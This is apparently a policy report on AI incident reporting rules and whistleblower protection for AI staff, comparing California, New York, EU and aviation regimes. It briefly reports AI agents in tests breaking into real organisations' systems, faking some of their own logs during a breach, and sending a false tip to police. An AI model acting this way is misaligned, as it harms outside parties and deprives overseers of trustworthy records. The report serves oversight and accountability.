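A narrower definition would produce far fewer reports. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs for similar events. Its cyber policy manager, Kyla Guru, told the August hearing that it had found three cases, or about one in 47,000, in which a model got into the systems of a real organisation. An office could easily handle three reports, and those are the cases it would most want to see. However, at least one of the models was not a frontier model, so a duty limited to frontier models would not have covered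 all three cases.

The volume objection is therefore strong against a duty to report all problematic behaviour, but weak against one limited to events that reach a real system or person outside the test. A wider duty could still be manageable if companies reported statistics. Banks track fraud losses against a normal level and act when losses exceed it. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring some AI harms similarly, with an abnormal change in their rate or severity as the trigger. They mean continuing harms, such as chatbots' effects on mental health, but the method could also work for attempted escapes.

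Another compromise, described in Bloomberg Government's article, would require reports only of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and leave reporting of near misses voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, similarly distinguishes formal incident reports from voluntary briefings, in which a developer might tell an agency about early test results. These briefings can be franker, but the companies with the most to hide can skip them. Reporting the Hugging Face breach might also have been voluntary under this compromise, since the breach caused no deaths.

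### Vague triggers

A company cannot reliably follow a reporting rule if its staff cannot tell which events it covers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. AI incidents may be harder to define, since even developers often disagree about why a model did something.

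Near misses make the problem worse, because someone has to judge what could have happened. Gomez and colleagues tested their own eight criteria, one of which covers near misses, on ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation and two for a lower-level alert. The other three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers themselves label a near miss.

However, the existing laws are also vague. Lawyers could disagree about what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means, and a European developer has to know which laws protect fundamental rights before it can tell whether a model has breached one. The state casualty and damage thresholds are precise, but they exclude almost all the incidents of 2026.

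European financial regulators chose measurable thresholds below the level of catastrophe. Their criteria for a major computer failure include whether it affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or costs more than €100,000. An AI law could similarly list a few observable events, such as a model gaining access to an outside system without permission or weights leaving the company. Staff can usually establish such facts within days, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Such a list would have covered the breach of Hugging Face and probably the Medicare breach. It might have missed the visa applications, because anyone may fill in a public form.

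### The incentive not to look

A developer that has to report incidents may decide to look for them less carefully. New York's duty to report begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which means a developer with poor logs may never have to report. Hoefer adds that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the developer knew and when.

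Whether a developer detects an incident already depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic found its three cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. In another case Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police in July, and the company did not notice until late September. KQED pointed out in July that silence from other leading developers did not mean they had had no similar events. Meta has since disclosed one, according to Mission Local.

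This objection also applies to the present laws, since a company that does not monitor its models will not notice when they deceive it. A wider duty could strengthen the incentive not to monitor, because more discoveries would have legal consequences. But it could also make reports routine, so that filing one would no longer suggest a scandal. Judging by aviation, the result depends on what happens to people who report. GovAI would therefore combine wider reporting with rules on which data developers must preserve and a trial of safe harbours for candid, early reports. Without a duty to keep records, most reports under a near-miss law would come from the companies that already look hardest for problems.

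### The House bill on dangerous model behaviour

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require frontier AI developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would report the most serious to congressional leaders.

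The bill is broader than the state laws because it includes dangerous capabilities. A developer might have to report that a model could help someone make a weapon, even if nobody had asked it to. The incident system, which otherwise covers things that have gone wrong, would then also cover test results.

The bill leaves the Commerce Department to decide which models to cover and to set the reporting thresholds, after consulting developers and other experts. Officials could then adjust the definition as models improve, but such decisions can take a long time, as the 2022 cyber law shows. The FRONTIER Act, the competing bill with duties for every frontier developer, writes its triggers into the text. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three of the four triggers don't require any harm.

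Congress has not enacted Moran's bill. In mid-September, Merken and Scarcella described federal legislation on reporting dangerous AI behaviour only as introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it becomes law first. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress under Democratic control.

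## How reports are handled, investigated and shared

Incident reporting should alert officials in time to limit the damage and give other developers enough information to avoid repeating the incident. The American state laws mostly serve the first purpose. California and New York require developers to send a short notice, which officials then review, but their reporting rules do not require anyone to find the cause, correct it or warn other companies.

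### From detection to shared lessons

The first choice in designing an incident reporting system is who has to watch for incidents. Developers hold the logs, but outsiders may be the first to see the effects. The voluntary federal guidance on control incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), recommends a channel through which affected outsiders can contact the developer. It comes from the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. New York's office must also accept reports from the public, though IRMI notes that it only has to review those from developers.

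The first notice involves a choice between speed and detail. New York asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A company can write that in an hour and file an amended report later. Asking for the cause as well would make the notice more useful, but the company would have to guess or delay the notice.

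Officials then triage the reports, deciding which need an emergency response, which need an investigation and which can just be filed. This is easier with an agreed severity scale, which the federal guidance leaves for future work. It also matters which agency does the triage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, distinguishes systems run by regulators from those run by other agencies. A regulator can order a company to fix a problem, but companies have more reason to be careful about what they tell it.

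Meanwhile, the developer has to preserve the evidence, often before anyone knows how serious the incident is. The federal agencies advise developers to run agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, which makes them easier to contain. But the evidence may disappear with the test environment unless somebody copies it first. A rule on records must therefore specify what to keep, for how long, and how to stop anyone from altering it.

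The developer, a regulator or an independent body can investigate an incident. The developer knows its systems best but has a stake in the findings. Someone must also confirm that the correction works before the agents run again, which raises the same problem. Someone must then decide how much to tell other developers. A detailed account helps them protect their own systems, but it may also help an attacker.

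### Deadlines, recipients and confidentiality

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for the companies that sign it. They have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment.

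| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority for imminent danger | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
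| Later reports | Optional amendment | Optional amendment | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
| Public access | Exempt from the state's public-records law | Exempt from the state's public-records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Public summary | Anonymised, every year from 2027 | Anonymised, every year from 2028 | None required by the code |

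Suppose that at 9:00 on Monday 4 January 2027 a developer's engineers discover that an intruder has copied the weights of its frontier model. Within minutes they also learn that the thief used the model to attack a hospital and that a patient was injured. The reports fall due as follows:

- Tuesday 5 January, 9:00: a warning to the police or another suitable authority under both state laws, if the developer has discovered that more people are in imminent danger.
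- Wednesday 6 January: a report to the EU's AI Office, if the attack caused serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Thursday 7 January, 9:00: the report to New York.
- Saturday 9 January: the report to the AI Office on the security breach.
- Tuesday 19 January: the report to California, and the AI Office's deadline for the patient's injury.

In practice, the developer would probably send the AI Office one report by the earliest deadline. If it reported on 9 January, an update would be due by 6 February. If it resolved the incident on 1 March, the final report would be due by 30 April.

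The deadlines change a great deal if, on that Monday, the engineers know only about the theft. Neither state's weight-theft clause applies until somebody is hurt, so only the European five-day period has clearly started. If the company learns of the injured patient at 9:00 on Friday, New York's report is due at 9:00 the following Monday and California's on 23 January. California might then learn of the theft 19 days after the company did.

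New York's 72-hour deadline is better for limiting damage, because a thief can do a lot in 15 days. But a company will rarely know the cause within 72 hours. The EU code's early notice with later updates seems better than either state's single report.

### What aviation learned from near misses

Aviation has two systems that AI policymakers often want to copy, one for confidential reports and one for investigating accidents. The confidential reporting system followed the crash of a TWA airliner into a mountain in Virginia in December 1974, which killed all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn pilots at other airlines.

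The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database or sending out a warning. The FAA cannot use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

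In 2001 Denmark made reports of aviation incidents confidential and protected people who filed them promptly from punishment, except in cases such as accidents or sabotage. The Danish air traffic control company Naviair received 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 a year. A rise that large is strong evidence that fear had kept people from reporting, though more reports do not by themselves make flying safer.

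A neutral recipient would be useful for AI too, but anonymity would be much harder to protect. A report from one of many thousands of pilots is hard to trace, whereas only about a dozen companies train the largest models. A description of an unreleased agent and what it attacked could identify the developer even if the report didn't name the company. Pilots also report their own mistakes, while an AI developer's report usually passes through management and lawyers.

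The United States relies on the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency of about 400 people, to investigate accidents. The board does not write safety rules or fine airlines. It invites the airline and the manufacturer to supply technical experts, but excludes their lawyers and insurers, and it writes the conclusions itself. Its recommendations are not binding, but by the board's own count recipients have adopted more than 80% of them. The transportation secretary must answer those addressed to the Department of Transportation within 90 days. Lawyers may not use the board's conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, though they can use the facts it collects.

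The board's independence and its use of company experts would both suit AI. However, its investigators start with flight recorders that every airliner must carry, while the records of an AI agent's actions depend mostly on what the developer chose to log. Unlike crash investigators, AI investigators can rerun the same episode hundreds of times if the developer has kept the model and its test environment.

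### Under-reporting in medicine, cars and cybersecurity

American manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days. In 1986 Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. Hospitals were not required to report at the time, so Congress extended the duty to them in 1990. The state AI laws have a similar gap, since they cover developers but not the businesses that use their models.

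Late reports remain common. In a 2025 *BMJ* study, Everhart and colleagues examined 4.4 million medical device reports. Manufacturers had filed 71% of them within 30 days and 9% more than 180 days after the first notice.

Secrecy caused a different failure at the FDA, which for years let some manufacturers send summaries of known problems to a database that doctors could not see. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the public database held 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. The FDA then closed the programme and published the old files. A surgeon who checked the public record would have badly underestimated the problem, even though the regulator had the information. The state AI laws could likewise leave people unaware of problems that regulators know about if the annual summaries are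 too general.

Crash reporting for cars shows how much incident counts depend on companies' ability to detect incidents. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. Its first release, covering about ten months, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. The agency warned against using the figures to compare manufacturers. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some rivals learned of crashes mainly from customers. Similarly, AI developers with thorough logs could look worse than careless ones because they detect and report more incidents.

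The crash rules also show that a government can punish dishonest reporting without punishing every accident. In October 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car hit her. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the federal agency, which later imposed a $1.5 million penalty. The company also admitted submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

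Victims of cyberattacks often stay silent too. After infiltrating the Hive ransomware group, the FBI found in 2023 that only about 20% of Hive's victims had contacted law enforcement. In 2022, Congress had passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The law needs a rule to put it into effect, and SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported in July that the rule had already missed its statutory deadline. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting White House review in November.

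The four-year delay shows the risk of passing an AI law that leaves the details to a later rule. CISA has meanwhile improved its existing form by adding fields based on a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. Standard fields would also help with AI, because officials could compare reports of escaped agents from different companies. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, suggests settling the public purpose of cyber reporting first, which would help officials decide what to ask on each form. A report meant to stop an attack has to arrive quickly, while one meant to improve standards can arrive later and contain more detail.

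### Punishment and candour

New York's law gives developers little assurance that their candid reports won't be used as evidence against them. Reports are exempt from the public-records law, but the office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue developers for violations. IRMI's summary of the law mentions no limit on using a report as evidence against the developer that wrote it. By contrast, NASA removes the names from pilots' reports before the FAA sees them.

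The 2022 cyber law contains a safe harbour that could work for AI. It exempts mandatory reports from freedom-of-information requests and keeps them, along with drafts written solely to prepare them, out of court. A company therefore loses little by writing a candid report. Victims can still sue over the attack and obtain the company's ordinary records.

Safe harbours can also protect companies that deserve punishment. The FAA has long offered leniency to airlines that disclose their own violations and fix them. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but kept flying them. The FAA counted 1,451 further flights before Southwest finished the inspections. The FAA later proposed a $10.2 million penalty, and Southwest paid $7.5 million.

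An AI safe harbour should therefore depend on what the developer does after reporting. The developer could lose the protection if it hid important facts, kept running the agents without fixing the fault, or had broken the law deliberately. It would also make sense to exclude incidents in which somebody died, because the public interest in a full account is much stronger in those cases. GovAI's plan to test safe harbours in a pilot scheme first seems wise, because the aviation evidence concerns individual pilots and air traffic controllers, whereas companies worry more about customers, investors and lawsuits. Nobody knows how much legal protection would change companies' behaviour.

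### Independent investigation and follow-up

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose the outside investigators and agreed with them on the scope of their work. GovAI says such voluntary investigations identified concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions open. It recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Current EU rules do not require independent investigations, even when a developer notifies the authorities.

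An independent investigator would need the power to demand records and interview staff, and funding that did not come directly from the company under investigation. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed a new government agency for this work, along with mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. A new agency would take years to build expertise. Until then, a government could appoint teams from existing research groups case by case, provided it set the terms.

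The Cyber Safety Review Board shows what can go wrong when an investigator has a weak legal footing. President Biden's administration created it in 2022 to study major hacks. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email accounts, and it criticised the company's security culture unusually bluntly. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacks of American telephone companies. Abolishing the accident board, by contrast, would take an act of Congress.

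GovAI's proposal on agent attribution addresses how to trace an action to the agent that took it and the company that ran it. Hoefer recounts that Philadelphia's police received a false tip in July and learned only in early October that it came from an Anthropic model. If the message had carried a reliable label, the police could have contacted Anthropic at once.

The developer would need to label the agent's messages, or record its traffic, at a point the agent cannot control, because an agent that escapes its limits could remove a label it attached itself. The federal guidance recommends sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, which could add the label or record the traffic. Attribution would still fail if the agent found another route to the internet, or if it ran on an open-weight model outside the developer's systems.

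GovAI also wants a list of the data that developers must preserve. A useful list would probably include the agents' instructions, their actions and written reasoning, alerts from monitoring systems, and the exact versions of the model and test environment. The records need protection from the agents as well as staff, since agents in the Hugging Face breach faked some of their own logs. The EU code already requires companies that sign it to keep incident documentation for at least five years. Keeping everything would be expensive and could expose users' private conversations, so a law might require full records for high-risk tests and only limited ones for ordinary use.

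Lastly, GovAI recommends that developers write plans to fix failures, that someone check whether developers carry out those plans, and that the whole industry learn from the failures. New York's report form covers none of this. A modest improvement would be a second form, due perhaps 60 days later, on which developers state the cause of the failure and the correction. Officials could ask for proof of the correction a few months after that.

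*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make incident reporting a legal duty because it classes frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, like nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. The regime would apply only after deployment, so it would not have covered the 2026 incidents that happened during tests.

### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

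On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions during tests, the Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to disclose such incidents immediately and to fix any harm quickly. Axios called this a "mandate" in its headline. The task force's leaders also warned they would not tolerate late reports, weak remedies or a "failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

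The demand has no clear legal basis. Neither Stan nor Hoefer cites a statute for it, and no federal law generally requires frontier developers to report such incidents to the White House. President Biden's 2023 order invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets a president collect information from industry. The task force had only the accord that AI executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". Companies still have practical reasons to comply, since the federal government buys their products and controls exports of their chips.

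The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) and other problems. Stan adds that, according to the White House, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The system may therefore depend on companies' goodwill, and "immediately" leaves unclear whether they have an hour or a week to report.

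The voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA appeared the next day and is much more specific. It sets out ten practices under five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Developers should give agents only the access they need, limit communication between them, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in security settings. Developers should also hold drills and build ways to stop agents quickly. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which developers test models.

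After an incident, according to Hoefer, the guidance calls for companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyze the root cause and strengthen controls before work resumes. It also includes contacting affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. The guidance covers far more of the process than the state laws do, but companies can ignore it.

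IRMI explains that New York's office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The federal guidance could qualify only if its reporting terms were about as strict as New York's 72-hour rule. A developer could then choose to follow the designated standard and send New York copies of its reports, but after that, failing to meet the standard would violate state law.

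### What public incident databases can measure

Journalists and researchers have built public databases that do not depend on reports to governments. The AI Incident Database, the best known, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 related reports in October 2025. It is useful for finding examples and spotting new kinds of harm, but it cannot show how risky AI is. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that the number of recorded incidents depends on three things, which can be written as a simple product:

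recorded incidents = amount of use x incidents per use x share of incidents recorded

If people use a system twice as much and the press becomes twice as likely to cover its failures, the database will show four times as many incidents, even though the system is no more dangerous. The count can also fall while a system becomes more dangerous, if journalists lose interest.

Abraham and colleagues tested this on self-driving cars, for which California requires collision reports and records of miles driven. Between July 2014 and February 2025, the public database listed 75 incidents, based on 565 media reports. It listed none in 57% of those months. The average delay between an incident and its report was 170 days, whereas California gives companies ten days to report a collision.

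The researchers found that statistical corrections alone could not recover the true risk from media reports. They propose that expert panels use the data to place each type of incident in one of six phases, from no known cases to rare and well-controlled ones, much as health officials describe the course of an epidemic. A phase is less precise than a rate but reflects the limits of the data better. Phases would also inform the public better than a striking sentence does. For example, four days after a blog post from the database called deepfake fraud "a default business model", a newspaper ran a headline attributing a similar claim to a study.

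The gaps are probably larger for frontier models. The press rarely hears about a failed test inside a company, and nobody publishes how many hours agents run internally. If developers gave officials that number with their incident reports, officials could at least calculate an incident rate. Agents built on open-weight models often have no developer watching them. Matias and Zhang note that people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the agents downloaded could work in unconstrained environments. They want independent reporting for these agents, which would have to rely heavily on users and victims.

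### Sharing reports without exposing them

Keeping reports confidential encourages candour but prevents other developers from learning from them. New York's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2028, so other developers might wait almost a year to read about an incident from January 2027. The summary must also be anonymised and aggregated, so if only one or two incidents occurred, the office may have to choose between identifying the company and leaving out useful details. Short technical warnings, sent to developers' security teams within days and without naming the company, would be more useful.

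Some developers already have a private arrangement of this kind. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about flaws, threats to their models and worrying capabilities, but finds the details of how they use it unclear. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has shared a serious failure. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

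New York's office may also share reports with other public bodies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports remain exempt from New York's public-records law, but that exemption does not apply to copies held by another state. Whether a journalist could obtain one of those copies would depend on that state's own law. States that use the financial-regulatory platform Narayan suggests would therefore need a confidentiality agreement as well as a secure connection.

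Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led an assessment of 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Their report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found that at most seven of the countries (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It used public information up to 31 August 2026 and did not survey governments, so it could have missed confidential channels. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in Britain's approach.

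Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international AI incident-reporting pilot at an online meeting of leaders on 28 October. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Wong wanted the lessons of serious incidents to reach other countries and companies systematically. Rival governments are unlikely to exchange raw reports that describe weaknesses in their leading companies' systems. They might accept a shorter account of the failure and the correction, with the company's name removed, which is roughly what NASA sends to airlines.

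## Legal protection for employees who report dangers

Companies write their own incident reports, so officials learn only what managers and lawyers decide to send. Employees can tell officials what the company leaves out, but they may lose their jobs and a good deal of money by doing so. Whistleblower laws are meant to reduce that risk.

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone who can act on it, such as a senior manager or a regulator. News stories also use the word for other kinds of protest. An employee who resigns over safety may not have reported anything an official could investigate. A researcher who publishes an essay about the company's culture is dissenting in public, and one who sends confidential documents to a journalist is leaking. One person may do all of these things, but the differences matter in court because most statutes protect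 only certain people who report certain problems to certain recipients.

### Dangers that break no law

In most of the United States an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason, so a whistleblower needs a statute that forbids dismissal for reporting. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that no single federal statute protects everybody in this way. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only by government employees. Private-sector protections usually apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most warnings about AI safety fall outside them. California's general law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. But it protects only reports of legal violations, according to LawAI's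 *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

Suppose an engineer believes that an AI agent could break out of a planned test and attack a hospital. If no rule forbids running the test that way, the engineer has no violation to report, and under the general law the company could fire the engineer for reporting the danger to the state. This gap is probably wider in AI than in aviation, where regulators have written so many detailed rules that a dangerous practice usually breaks one of them.

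Transparency laws narrow the gap indirectly. Once a company is legally required to follow its published safety framework, departing from it becomes a violation that any employee can report.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

The problem became public in 2024, when the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but Sayidali and colleagues note that the law had offered him little protection.

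In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that barred criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism and not to retaliate against anyone who went public after other routes had failed.

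California's SB 53 turned part of that list into law in September 2025. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, though only inside the company, and bans contracts that stop covered staff from making protected reports. It does not explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even when the danger is imminent, so a non-disparagement agreement that allowed reports to officials could still be lawful.

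### What SB 53 protects

The main protections are in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw, a legal publisher, reproduces as it stood on 1 January 2026:

- The section protects "covered employees". The definition, also on FindLaw, limits these to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".
- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that a catastrophic risk from the developer's activities poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the developer has broken the frontier AI law.
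- The employee may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem.
- The developer may not punish the employee for such a report or use a policy or contract to prevent it. It must also give covered staff clear notice of these rights.
- A large developer must run an internal process for anonymous reports, for which a good-faith belief is enough. It must update the person who reported every month and show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses.

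The definition of a covered employee is unclear, and courts may have to settle it. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since stealing a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks.

The law does not cover contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists their removal among the late amendments. San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, argues that the law creates an illusion of protection because its fine print excludes many jobs and circumstances.

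Section 1102.5 still protects an employee without safety duties who reports a violation of SB 53 itself, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to report an incident. But an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only if they are a covered employee and link the danger to a catastrophic risk. A model that seemed likely to kill 40 people would not qualify. A model that might kill hundreds in separate accidents would not qualify either, because the definition requires a single incident.

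The law protects employees more strongly once a dispute reaches court. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This much higher standard helps employees because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A judge can also temporarily block the punishment, and must consider whether the punishment would deter other covered employees from using their rights. Employees who win may recover their legal fees.

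State fines for retaliation are small. LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The threat of an employee lawsuit is a better deterrent.

SB 53 could protect a covered employee who reports a danger to an official with no power to act on it. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. The Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports, but it is not on the law's list of recipients for warnings about catastrophic risk.

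### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Staff in New York must rely on the state's general Labor Law, which is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It protects former employees and individual contractors as well as current staff. It also covers anyone who reasonably believes that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. However, employees usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger.

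Besides the protection in its frontier law, Illinois has a general Whistleblower Act, which legislators expanded from January 2025. The general act covers employees who believe in good faith that their employer is breaking the law or endangering workers or the public. An employee on an ordinary product team in Chicago may therefore have more freedom to report a dangerous model than a colleague in San Francisco, where several of the largest developers are headquartered.

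Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive protects contractors, job applicants, former staff, and relatives who could suffer retaliation. LawAI thinks California's lack of similar protection for relatives could discourage reports, because spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent or obvious.

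The European directive still covers only reports about breaches of the law or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. This limit matters less than it would in California, because the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, so ignoring a serious danger would probably be an infringement. But the Act may not cover models that a company only uses internally, and a report about such a model might not qualify. An employee in California could also send a report to the AI Office in Brussels, but might struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

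| Law | Who can report | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the frontier law |
| California, general law | All employees | Violations of law |
| New York, general law | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Violations of law, or substantial and specific danger to the public |
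| Illinois, general law | Employees | Violations of law, or substantial and specific danger to workers or the public |
| EU directive | Current, former and prospective staff, and contractors | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Federal bill, not in force | Employees, and contractors in one version | Violations of law, security failures, or substantial and specific danger |

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans as co-sponsors. The bill would protect people who report violations of law, security failures, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest protection yet drafted for AI employees, partly because it has no catastrophic-risk threshold like California's.

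Under the bill, a worker could report a danger to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager, according to Legisletter's guide, *S. 1792*. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay. An engineer on $600,000 a year who won after 18 months out of work would receive $1.8 million, whereas California can fine an employer $10,000 per violation. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to send these disputes to private arbitration, where the public would hear little about them.

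Senator Chuck Grassley's office argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage staff from speaking even to Congress, and says that 22 groups have endorsed the bill. In June 2026 the bill was still in the Senate's health and labour committee. That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical terms, which also covered contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

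### Who the law would have protected in 2026

Several people left Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 over safety concerns or after disputes about safety. Their cases show how much an employee's legal protection depends on what they report and to whom.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could end humanity. Mills reported that he had worked there for four months and left two months before any equity would have become his to keep. He also told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its rivals. Coxon resigned and dissented publicly, although her headline calls him a whistleblower. Anthropic did not dismiss him, and he reported no violation to an official. No American whistleblower law would repay equity that an employee gave up by choosing to leave.

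David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports behind 12 OpenAI launches, quit around the start of October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued in *The Atlantic* that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he blamed its culture rather than a missing rule. He repeated the criticism to Simon (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. A poor culture is hard to report under any of these laws because it may produce neither a violation nor a specific danger. The 2024 dispute over exit agreements mattered because Robinson's freedom to write the essay depended mainly on what he had signed.

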